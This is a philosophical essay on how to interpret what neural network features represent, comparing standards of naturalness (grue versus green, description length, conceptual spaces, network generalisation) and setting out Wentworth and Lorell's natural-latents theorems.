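We could penalise complex maps instead of banning them. Researchers who used probes debated this idea years earlier, because a flexible enough probe can memorise almost any set of labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which researchers assign labels at random and test how well a probe learns them. If the probe learns random labels as well as real ones, we learn little about the network from its success with the real ones. Aryaman Arora and colleagues later used the same check in causal abstraction.

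Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring description length instead. Suppose someone has a network's activations for a set of photographs, and we want to send them the labels. We send a probe and corrections for the labels it gets wrong. The fewer bits this takes, the more easily the labels can be recovered from the activations.

Suppose a feature has a slightly different score for each of 1,000 photographs. One interpretation is that the feature stands for green. A probe with one cut-off needs 10 bits and gets 20 photographs wrong. Identifying those 20 takes about 138 more bits, because there are about 2¹³⁸ ways to choose 20 photographs from 1,000, so the total is about 148 bits. Another interpretation is that the feature shows whether the object's catalogue number is even. The catalogue numbers are unrelated to the pictures, so the labels work like a control task, and a flexible probe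 has to memorise about one bit per photograph, or about 1,000 bits in total.

| Interpretation | Accuracy | Bits for probe | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 98% | 10 | 138 | 148 |
| Even catalogue number | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The catalogue number does better on accuracy, but green does much better on description length. Because the method measures both fit and simplicity in bits, it also specifies how much of one to trade for the other, which Lewis's proposal did not. The number of bits still depends on how we choose to encode probes, and Sutter and colleagues say that researchers never settled the debate about probe complexity.

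Grue still ties with green, as it did with ordinary probes. A worse problem is that the interpretation "whatever puts this feature above the cut-off" gets the best possible score, with 10 bits for the probe and no corrections. Similarly, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit, the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, is a faithful interpretation of itself but not a useful one.

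Under the interpretation that fits perfectly, the feature can never be wrong. To say that it misrepresents 20 photographs as green, we have to prefer an interpretation that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about algorithms. Suppose a network solves the matching task for every pair of symbols except one. We could say that it runs the ordinary algorithm and makes a mistake on that pair, or that it runs a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may be more explanatory, perhaps because attributing simpler algorithms generally leads to better predictions. So it seems that networks can represent things incorrectly only if we prefer some interpretations for reasons other than fit.

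### Many explanations of one small network

Even simple maps can allow several interpretations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation of a given type. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first.

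The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. In the first, they searched for circuits that could do the task without the rest of the network, and then for logical operations that matched what the units in each circuit did. They found many perfect circuits, and more than one perfect interpretation of a given circuit. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched the same network with perfect accuracy, each in several different places.

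These explanations used groups of ordinary units rather than the elaborate maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, so restricting the maps to linear ones would not have removed the ties. A defender of unique interpretations could plausibly reply that two separate circuits which each do the task are both really there, because a network may contain redundant parts. This reply is less plausible when the same units of one circuit support conflicting interpretations. An interpretationist like Lewis would say there is no fact about which of these interpretations is correct unless some further constraint breaks the tie.

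Méloux and colleagues consider whether we need a unique explanation. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network might be satisfied with any explanation that helps them do so. That is reasonable for a network that only computes "exclusive or", since all the explanations predict the same answers. It is less satisfactory if we want to know what a network represents, or if the explanations disagree about untested inputs.

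### Do new inputs settle it?

Sutter and colleagues suggest that a good alignment map should generalise beyond the examples used to find it. Their main experiment with language models tested maps on new sentences, but these could contain names from the training sentences. When training and testing used entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters, which showed that their earlier success on it was spurious. On the trained version, non-linear maps were still perfect and linear ones did reasonably well.

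This test doesn't restore a unique interpretation, because a map can pass it without revealing how the network works. In the matching task, the high scores on untrained networks were measured on new inputs. In the task with three pairs, non-linear maps generalised almost equally well for the algorithm that a network had learned to use and for the one it hadn't.

We also have to decide which new inputs matter. The problem with the untrained language model showed up with new names but not with new sentences. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes a related point: how well an abstraction generalises depends on the conditions under which researchers learned it. We can never finish testing every possible input, so we might require success only on relevantly similar ones. But then we need a standard of similarity, which naturalness was supposed to provide.

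Geiger and colleagues respond differently to the theorem. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if any map connects the two, but deny that every such claim explains much. Suppose a child can do the matching task with shapes and faces. If the child really uses the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided they can tell "up" from "down". Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models, where locating variables with linear maps helped to predict performance on altered tasks. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might be tested on the same question with prices in Turkish lira.

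This gives us a good reason to reject a map that works like a table of answers, since the table has no entries for arrows or lira. But Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the system, the task and what we want to explain. Two explanations could also make the same successful predictions. We can use their account to identify useful interpretations, but there may be more than one.

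Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network's behaviour has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structure the network has learned. A faithful explanation, in their sense, must match the network's activations at every layer as well as its outputs, which excludes explanations that merely imitate its behaviour. However, an algorithm about matching pairs is not stated in terms of activations, so comparing it with the network requires a map between them. If any map is allowed, the constructions in Sutter and colleagues' proof meet this requirement too.

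Some differences between maps don't matter. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports that when the relevant functions are non-linear, its method can recover hidden variables only up to an arbitrary reversible transformation, so it might find the cube of a quantity instead of the quantity itself. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out when such changes are harmless in a representation divided into blocks of coordinates, with one block for each concept. We can rewrite the coordinates within each block in any reversible way, and move them around, without changing the effects of interventions on the concepts, as long as we keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change disrupts at least one possible set of concepts built on those blocks.

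This result gives a principled objection to the strange interpretation of D₁ and D₂. If each of those units is a block, B₂ depends on both blocks, so we can't change it by setting one block to a fixed value. But Zaghw and colleagues take the division into blocks as given. Someone who starts with B₁ and B₂ as the blocks can make the same objection to D₂, which is 1 when B₁ and B₂ are equal and 0 when they differ.

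## Should naturalness be measured by the world, the interpreter or the network?

Any measure of naturalness needs a starting point. Lewis counted connectives in a language based on physics, and researchers who prefer linear maps start from the way a network adds up its activations. Someone who starts from "grue" and "bleen" gets a different ranking. The starting point could come from the world, the people who interpret the network, or the network itself. All three can rank green above grue as an interpretation of the classifier's feature, but they give different rankings in harder cases.

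### The kinds of all the sciences

Lewis took his standard of naturalness from the world, but he limited it to physics. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams considers a wider version that draws on work by Jonathan Schaffer. On this view, we should expect perfectly natural properties wherever we find laws, causes and real similarities, and we find these in geology, biology and ecology as well as in physics. We can then define ordinary properties in the vocabulary of all the sciences, which makes many definitions much shorter.

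Scientists who study vision or camouflage talk about green, so it should have a short definition. They don't talk about grue, whose definition has to mention green, blue and a date. The wider standard also handles the wolves and the snow better than physics does. Wolves are a kind in biology and snow is a kind in meteorology, so neither is far more natural than the other. We can then use evidence about the network to decide between them.

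Williams points out that shoes and other artefacts remain a problem, since they aren't scientific kinds. The wider standard also threatens Lewis's larger project of explaining how a physical world contains representation at all. If the kinds of psychology are perfectly natural, then beliefs and desires are too, and if semantics is a science, so perhaps is reference. Naturalness could then no longer explain representation in terms of something more basic. A researcher who only wants to know what a feature stands for can accept this.

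### Why care about natural properties?

Shamik Dasgupta raised a more general challenge in 2018. Even if the world singles out some properties as natural, why should we think and speak in terms of those rather than others? Sider (2022) sets out this challenge and tries to answer it in *Dasgupta's Detonation*.

Lewis could answer that favouring natural properties is part of what reference is. But we can invent a rival relation, "shmeference", which favours grue-like variants of natural properties ("shmatural" properties). The word "green" then refers to green and shmefers to grue. Similarly, we could say the classifier's feature represents green and "shmepresents" grue. Dasgupta asks why we should care more about a relation that favours natural properties than about one that favours shmatural properties.

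We might reply that we asked what the feature represents, so talk of what it shmepresents changes the subject. Sider thinks this reply is correct in the end but comes too early. Suppose some people grow more confident that the next raven won't be black each time they see a black one, and they say this is what they mean by "reasonable". If we can say only that we mean something else by the word, our own way of reasoning begins to look like an arbitrary choice.

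Sider therefore asks when another possible meaning for a word makes a claim less objective. Some bars call any drink in a V-shaped glass a martini, while purists don't. Either use would serve us equally well, so there is nothing objective to discover about whether a drink made with apple liqueur is a martini. Suppose, though, that there is exactly one atom of lithium on Mars, and let "lithium-minus" mean all lithium except that atom. If "lithium" meant lithium-minus, "there is lithium on Mars" would be false, yet it is an objective fact that there is lithium on Mars. Sider explains this by arguing that lithium-minus is far less natural than lithium. A rival meaning makes a claim less objective only if it would play the same role in our language and is at least as natural.

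This gives Sider an answer to Dasgupta. The claim that scientists should look for laws stated in natural terms would be false if "should" had a shmatural meaning. But that meaning is much less natural than its actual meaning, so it doesn't threaten the claim's objectivity.

Sider accepts that the answer relies on naturalness to defend naturalness, because he only wants to show that someone who already believes in natural properties can resist the challenge. He succeeds, but a researcher with no opinion about the structure of reality still has no reason to adopt the world's standard. Dasgupta doesn't deny that we should theorise in terms of properties like green, but he thinks facts about us explain why, such as Goodman's point that people have always generalised about green and never about grue.

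### Definitions in English

If the explanation lies in us, we could measure a concept's naturalness by the length of its definition in a human language. In English, "green" is a single word and grue takes a long phrase, so this standard favours green. It also favours the concept of a shoe, because "shoe" is a single word too.

Williams considers this proposal mainly to show its faults. Suppose French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green". "Vert" then surely stands for a slightly bluer range of shades. But if English words set the standard, the English range is the more eligible content, and French speakers are mistaken about the bluest shades they call "vert". Similarly, if a network's feature responds to a range of shades slightly bluer than green, an English-speaking researcher could label it "green" and count its responses to the bluest shades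 as errors.

Williams also imagines creatures called Ectoplasmians, whose surroundings contain nothing important that we have a word for. They could surely think and talk about those surroundings, but a standard based on English would count everything they talk about as a poor candidate. Finally, English is too flexible to exclude much. We can give a bizarre property a one-word definition by pointing to a sample of it and calling the property "that".

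Choosing English over French or Mandarin is also somewhat arbitrary. Williams argues that this matters only if facts about reference explain other things, because then they can't depend on something as miscellaneous as the contents of an English dictionary. It seems to matter for networks, since researchers hope that what a feature stands for will help explain what the network does.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, make a related complaint about theories of content in general. They think the contents of an AI system's states depend on things outside the system, such as its history, but that existing theories of this kind are anthropocentric, or too closely modelled on human beings. Their main example is an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which gives a customer named Lucie a credit score of 550. Lucie points to a unit in the middle of the network that has produced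 the number 13,483 and asks what the number means. The bank replies that it means nothing in particular. The bank may be right, but an English standard would favour this reply whenever the correct answer has no short English translation.

### Similarity and convexity

We can also measure naturalness by how people judge similarity instead of by their words. In Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, a concept is a region in a space where similar things lie close together. To build such a space for colours, researchers ask people how similar various colour patches are, then arrange the patches so that the distances between them match the answers as closely as possible (Scholz 2025, *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*). The resulting space has dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness.

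Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts are convex regions, meaning that everything between any two points in the region is also in it. Green is convex because any shade between two shades of green is also green. To test grue, we need a space that includes the date each object was first observed. Take a green object first observed a year before T and a blue one first observed a year after T. Both are grue, but halfway between them is a turquoise object first observed at T, which is not grue because it is neither green nor blue. Grue is therefore not convex in this space, while green still is.

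Someone who starts from "grue" and "bleen" could draw the space differently, swapping the places of green and blue after T, so that grue would be convex and green would not. Gärdenfors can answer that we aren't free to choose the space, because it has to match people's judgements, and people find green emeralds after T similar to those before it. This is a good answer, but it makes convexity depend on how people judge similarity. Scholz accordingly distinguishes concepts that are economical for a mind to use from concepts that mark objective divisions in the world.

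Hampton (2024) argues in *Varieties of Natural Concepts* that many everyday concepts don't rest on similarity. Whales and bats are both mammals despite looking very different. Receiving stolen goods is a crime only if the accused knew they were stolen, and someone who didn't know may have behaved in the same way. Judging naturalness by convexity in a space of appearances would therefore count against "mammal", although the concept does well by the standard of the sciences. Convexity is more useful for simple perceptual features, such as the classifier's feature for green.

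We could build the space from a network's activations instead of by asking people, placing two photographs close together if the network responds to them similarly. Convex regions of this space would then correspond to concepts that are economical for that network. An ordinary photograph classifier receives no dates, so it responds to the same picture in the same way before and after T, and its space has no direction along which grue could differ from green. This replaces the interpreter's standard with the network's, although distances between activations depend on our choice of coordinates.

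### What a network learns from a few examples

Another way to apply the network's standard, without using coordinates, is to look at how the network generalises. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that all learners do equally well on average across every possible way the data could be. A learner that succeeds in our world must therefore favour some patterns over others. We can identify these patterns by teaching it many small tasks and seeing how it applies what it learned to new cases.

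Suppose a network receives dates as well as photographs. We train it on arbitrary labels for early green and early blue objects, then test how it labels late ones.

| Labels we teach | If it generalises by colour | If it generalises by grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| early green: A, early blue: B | late green: A, late blue: B | late green: B, late blue: A |
| early green: B, early blue: A | late green: B, late blue: A | late green: A, late blue: B |

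Vafa and colleagues use two scores for tasks like this. One measures how often the network gives the same label to inputs that a proposed theory puts in the same group, and the other measures how often it gives different labels to inputs from different groups. Both scores depend on the groups, not on whether we describe the groups with "green" and "blue" or with "grue" and "bleen", so Goodman's trick of changing the vocabulary doesn't affect them.

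We still have to propose the groups, a limitation Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. Their method also examines the whole network, so to apply it to a single feature we would have to disable the feature and see whether the network still generalises in the same way.

They tried the method on networks that had learned the board game Othello from records of 20 million games. Almost all the moves the networks proposed were legal, which suggests that they keep track of the board. But when the networks learned new tasks, they often treated different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it frequently produced the wrong board with the right set of legal moves. Some of the network's states may therefore be better interpreted as "the moves that are legal now" than as "the position on the board", the interpretation that is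 obvious to people.

Other results in the same study complicate this. The researchers trained networks to predict which player had more pieces, a fact the legal moves alone don't determine. A transformer that had already learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The first transformer had evidently learned something about the board beyond the legal moves.

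### Newton or Kepler?

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and the distance between them. In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen.

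They then made 100 small datasets of orbits, labelled with numbers calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the quantities that matter in Newton's theory. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and examined its predictions for new orbits. A network that generalised in Newton's way would make similar predictions for orbits with similar values of these quantities. The copies often gave similar predictions for very different orbits and different predictions for very similar ones.

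The network did no better with the force itself. After further training on examples of the force, its predictions for our solar system were poor. The researchers also used a program to search for the formula that best summarised its predictions in other systems. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them didn't include distance. When the program was applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses and positions, it found Newton's formula every time.

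Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's answers correlated at 0.91 with the true force, where 1 would be perfect. A probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's processing. After the kind of further training that Vafa and colleagues used, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05. Every star in the examples for this further training had the same mass, and the training weakened the network's representation of speed and distance. Internò and colleagues conclude that the test destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure.

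The two findings are compatible. A probe shows that information is available in a network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relies on that information when it learns something new. But the second study reveals a weakness in the network's standard. If teaching a network a new task changes its features, we learn how the altered network generalises, not what the original features stood for. With a language model we can avoid this by putting the examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights. Vafa and colleagues did this with three language models from 2025, giving them ten known forces for each solar system without saying that they were forces, and most of the predictions were poor.

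Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a small change in design affects which theory a network's activations resemble. By Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to work out the next one if they are close together in time. Liu and colleagues therefore gave some networks only two past positions as input and gave others 100. They then used linear probes to look for the force and the measurements of the ellipse, where a score of 1 means that the probe recovers a quantity exactly.

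| Past positions available | Score for force | Score for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately. Force is the more natural quantity for both networks by the world's standard, because it appears in the laws of nature. But a researcher who looked for force first in the network with the longer memory would miss the quantities it encodes best. Which quantities are natural for a network depends on its input and its task, even when two networks learn about the same planets.

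### Patterns that people cannot see

In image classifiers, the interpreter's standard clearly differs from the network's. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) called a property of an image useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does after someone makes the most damaging tiny change to each image. One way to measure this correlation is to score the property +1 for each image in which it points to the right label and −1 for each in which it points to the wrong one, then average the scores.

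| Property | Ordinary photographs | After the worst tiny changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ear shape, right 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A faint texture, right 95% of the time | 0.9 | −1 |

The texture is useful but not robust, because in this example a change too small for people to notice can always reverse it. Ordinary training still rewards the network for using it. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

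They ran the experiments with altered images that Buckner drew on. They labelled each image with the mistaken answer that the alteration caused, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, so the whole set looked mislabelled to a person. New networks trained on these images still succeeded with ordinary photographs, so they must have learned from the patterns that people can't see.

Later studies disagree about how strange the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes Ilyas and colleagues' account and describes the patterns as noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are linked to patterns that people recognise, and so may be easier to interpret than they look. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies adversarial examples that don't use these patterns and seem to be blind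 spots of one particular network. So an odd response isn't enough to show that a network has an alien concept.

Buckner also suggests that some of the patterns may be artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph is evidence of where the light came from, but the camera produced it and it isn't part of the scene. Some birds, though, see colours that we can't, and those colours are real features of their plumage. To tell artefacts from real features, Buckner recommends checking whether very different methods of learning detect the same pattern, and whether changing it has the effects we would expect. A lens flare fails the second test because moving it in the photograph doesn't move the sun.

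A network can represent an artefact even if scientists shouldn't rely on it. If a feature responds to lens flares wherever they appear, and the network uses it to find the sun, "lens flare" may be the correct interpretation, even if flares matter little to astronomy. If we measured naturalness by the world, we would be more inclined to interpret the feature as "sun", and would then miss that the network can't find the sun when a photograph has no flare.

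### Teaching concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn a concept even if they have no word for it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They selected some that seemed to be missing from human games and taught them to four grandmasters by showing the players positions and the moves AlphaZero would choose. The grandmasters then found AlphaZero's moves in new positions more often than they had before the training.

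This suggests a looser version of the interpreter's standard, on which a concept counts as natural if people could learn it from examples. AlphaZero's concepts would meet this standard but the invisible textures would not, at least while people have to rely on their eyes. The world's standard gives little guidance here, because chess positions aren't a kind in any science.

But the grandmasters face the same difficulty as Karl's interpreters. Any set of example positions fits many concepts, and a grandmaster may have learned a different one that leads to the same moves. Success in new positions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. With only four players, some of the improvement could also have come from practice.

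### When grue is the right answer

Any of the three standards would be useless if it never allowed a feature to stand for grue. The classifier mentioned earlier receives dates and learns to group early green objects with late blue ones. If one of its features responds to this group, then changing only the date on a photograph of an emerald, from a year before T to a year after it, switches the feature off. "Grue" is then plainly a better interpretation of the feature than "green".

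Switching the labels during training isn't enough to make a network represent grue. Suppose the trainers reward a second network for detecting green during the first half of its training and blue during the second half, and never give it any dates. The network doesn't follow their grue-like rule. It responds to green at first and gradually comes to respond to blue after the switch. It would need some access to the date to represent grue the way the first network does.

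To work out how much evidence the grue interpretation needs, we can extend the earlier method of measuring interpretations in bits. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs and a feature that follows the grue rule perfectly. The probe takes 10 bits under either interpretation. We add 30 bits to the grue interpretation because it is less natural. To the green interpretation, we add the bits needed to list the photographs it gets wrong, which are those from after T.

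| Photographs from after T | Cost of "green" | Cost of "grue" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 bits | 40 bits |
| 3 | 37 bits | 40 bits |
| 4 | 45 bits | 40 bits |
| 500 | 1,005 bits | 40 bits |

With no photographs from after T, green is the better interpretation only because it is more natural. With three, we should still say that the feature stands for green and has made three mistakes. With four or more, grue is the better interpretation. If the penalty for grue were 300 bits instead of 30, it would take more exceptions to make grue the better interpretation, but 500 would still be more than enough.

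### What should outweigh naturalness?

The 30-bit penalty for grue was arbitrary, and its size should depend on how we measure naturalness. If we measure it by the world, the penalty depends on how grue relates to scientific kinds. If we measure it by the interpreter, the penalty depends on our words or our sense of similarity. In both cases it is the same for every network. If we measure naturalness by the network, we could set the penalty by how many more examples the network needs to learn a grue-like task than a colour task. The penalty would then be high for most networks, but it might disappear for one trained only on labels that switch at T.

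For a researcher who wants to know what a feature stands for, the network's standard seems the best of the three. It explains why force is a good first guess for one network that predicts orbits and a poor one for another, and it doesn't penalise a concept just because people lack a word for it. Its main disadvantage is that it makes some errors impossible. If a network treats snow as a sign of wolves in every task, its own standard favours interpreting the feature as "snow", so we can't say the network has a mistaken concept of a wolf. We can still say it makes a mistake if its trainers wanted it to find wolves, but then the standard of correctness comes from the trainers.

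Suppose we change the one thing on which two candidate interpretations differ, and the feature follows the less natural candidate. We should then give up the more natural one, whichever standard of naturalness we use. Changing the date on the emerald's photograph and removing the snow from a picture of a wolf are both tests of this kind. How a network extends a new task to unfamiliar cases is also good evidence, as long as teaching the task hasn't altered the feature, but a probe's accuracy is weaker evidence.

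None of these tests can decide between green and grue for the original classifier, because it receives no dates that could be changed and its behaviour can't depend on them. Only a preference for natural contents can then break the tie, and green is more natural than grue whether naturalness is measured by the sciences, the English language or the network's own way of generalising.

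## What does the natural abstractions hypothesis say, and what has been proved?

The natural abstractions hypothesis is the conjecture that a wide range of learners in our world converge on the same high-level concepts. If networks tended to learn the same concepts as people, researchers could try human concepts first without settling how to measure naturalness. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, developed the hypothesis in a series of posts and later worked on the mathematics with David Lorell. They start from the problem that two models can make all the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. They trace this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, and it is similar to Lewis's, though they don't discuss him.

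### Three claims

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away. A gear consists of a vast number of atoms, but we need only its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth attributes this to noise and chaos, which wipe out most details. If balls bounce around in a box, any uncertainty about their positions grows until we have no idea where they are. We still know their number and total energy, because these never change.

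Human-compatibility is the claim that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and convergence is the claim that many kinds of learner use roughly the same ones. Either could be false even if abstractability is true. Human concepts might depend mostly on instinct and culture. Or people might use the summaries while networks succeed in other ways, as the Othello networks seem to have done when they grouped boards by their legal moves.

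An interpreter also needs the shared concepts to be clearly distinct. Wentworth claims in the discussion of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* that no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to another. This would explain how we can teach someone a word with a few examples, since the learner would have few possible meanings to choose from. People who have never seen snow may lack the concept, but if they acquire it, there will be no doubt about which concept they have.

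Other participants in that discussion doubted that human concepts are so uniform. One suggested that our concept of justice depends on our social instincts, and therefore on accidents of evolution, far more than our concept of a tree does. Another described traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by picturing how a third island moves relative to the stars. Some anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, but it may be imaginary. The navigators also had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above. People with similar brains had developed different concepts for the same task. This is a problem for the claim that our world allows only one useful set of abstractions, but not for the claim that it allows useful abstractions at all.

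Phrases like "a wide range of learners" also make the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can treat any learner with strange concepts as an exception. Precise theorems would help, and Wentworth's early "telephone theorem" was a step towards them. In a chain of variables where each depends only on the one before, information about the first variable can be lost but never regained. Roughly, the theorem is that the only information to survive indefinitely is what each variable eventually passes on perfectly to the next. But it doesn't show that the surviving information is compact, as abstractability requires. It also concerns infinite distances, while most concepts, such as how fast a gear turns, matter only at moderate ones.

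### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a definition that doesn't involve infinite distances. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose we observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
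2. **Redundancy.** We can work out Λ from either part alone: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Any small region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, observing the molecules in one region adds almost no information about those in a distant region.

Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how far a latent falls short. The mediation error is the information that the two parts still share once we know Λ. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains when we have seen only one part. If an event has probability p, our uncertainty about whether it happens is

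h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and about 0.88 bits for an event with probability 0.3.

### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads (its bias) is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and we flip it in two batches of 100. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because once we know it, the results of one batch don't help us predict the other.

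Redundancy nearly holds. Each head multiplies the odds that the bias is 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds are (7/3)²⁰, or about 23 million to 1. Averaged over all possible results, one batch leaves about 0.00006 bits of uncertainty about the bias.

A grue-like rival to the bias, the "reversed bias", equals the bias if flip 17 of the first batch is tails. If that flip is heads, the reversed bias is 0.3 when the bias is 0.7, and 0.7 when the bias is 0.3. Anyone who has seen the first batch can work out the reversed bias, but someone who has seen only the second batch knows the bias and not the result of flip 17. That leaves them with about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the reversed bias, so it fails redundancy.

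The reversed bias also fails mediation. It can be 0.7 because the bias is 0.7 and flip 17 is tails, or because the bias is 0.3 and flip 17 is heads. Each combination has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so we learn nothing about the actual bias from the reversed bias. Given the reversed bias, the two batches therefore still share nearly a full bit of information. We can exclude this rival without comparing the lengths of definitions.

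Some pairs of parts have no interesting natural latent. Suppose half of all people like coriander, and siblings agree about it 90% of the time. If the latent is the older sibling's taste, mediation holds, but redundancy fails because knowing the younger sibling's taste leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the latent. If the latent never varies, redundancy holds trivially, but mediation fails because the siblings' tastes still share about 0.53 bits. An exact natural latent exists only if some piece of information can be determined with certainty from either part alone, and the parts are independent given that information.

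### When one agent's concept is a function of another's

Imagine that Alice and Bob have each built a model of X₁ and X₂, with latents Λᴬ and Λᴮ that may look nothing alike. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his could work out the value of hers. They make three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts.
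2. They assign the same probability to every combination of observations of those parts.
3. Both of their latents satisfy mediation.

The main theorem is that Alice has this guarantee, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

A natural latent is enough because, if Bob's latent didn't fully determine Alice's, redundancy means the missing information could be determined from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. The two parts would then share information that Bob's latent doesn't contain, which mediation rules out. Nothing less is enough, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It satisfies mediation trivially, since once we know X₁, seeing it again tells us nothing new about X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, which gives us redundancy.

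If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent and ε_red is the redundancy error of Alice's. Suppose Alice thinks in terms of the coin's bias. Any latent of Bob's that mediates perfectly then settles the bias to within about 0.0001 bits. For example, Bob might think in terms of the bias together with the result of flip 17. We can translate his concept into hers by ignoring the flip, but we can't translate hers into his. If both latents were natural, we could translate in both directions.

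In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about what she recorded, mainly because the bias might be close to 0.5. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

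The theorem concerns translation between models, not how they are learned, so it doesn't prove convergence. Wentworth and Lorell suggest informally that learners with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents, since a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts. This is plausible, but a learner could also store a larger mediator like Bob's. The theorem also assumes that the models assign equal probabilities, which is demanding. Many image classifiers don't assign probabilities to pictures, and if they did, those that detect patterns invisible to people would make different predictions from ours.

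*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves a related result in machine learning. A learner can identify hidden concepts without assuming what type they are or how they produce the data, if the classes in the data are diverse enough. This result starts from a division into classes, much as Wentworth and Lorell's starts from a division into parts.

### Rivals that pass

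Mediation and redundancy exclude the reversed bias, but they can't distinguish a latent from a relabelled version of it. This is harmless if Bob writes 1 for a bias of 0.3 and 0 for a bias of 0.7. It matters more when a latent has several components. Suppose we can measure a gear's rotation speed and temperature from any patch of it, and that this pair is a natural latent. Then the pair made up of their product and ratio is also a natural latent, because we can recover the speed and temperature from it. We can't tell from the conditions which pair contains the real concepts.

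Grue passes in the same way. Suppose every object is either green or blue. We can describe each object by its colour and whether someone first observed it before T, or by whether it is grue or bleen and whether someone first observed it before T. Each description is a function of the other, so if one is a natural latent, both are.

The theorem also doesn't account for how hard a translation is to compute. Bob's latent could be an encrypted version of Alice's, in which case hers is a function of his that nobody could compute in practice. Unrestricted alignment maps have a similar problem, because almost any algorithm fits a network if the map can be complicated enough.

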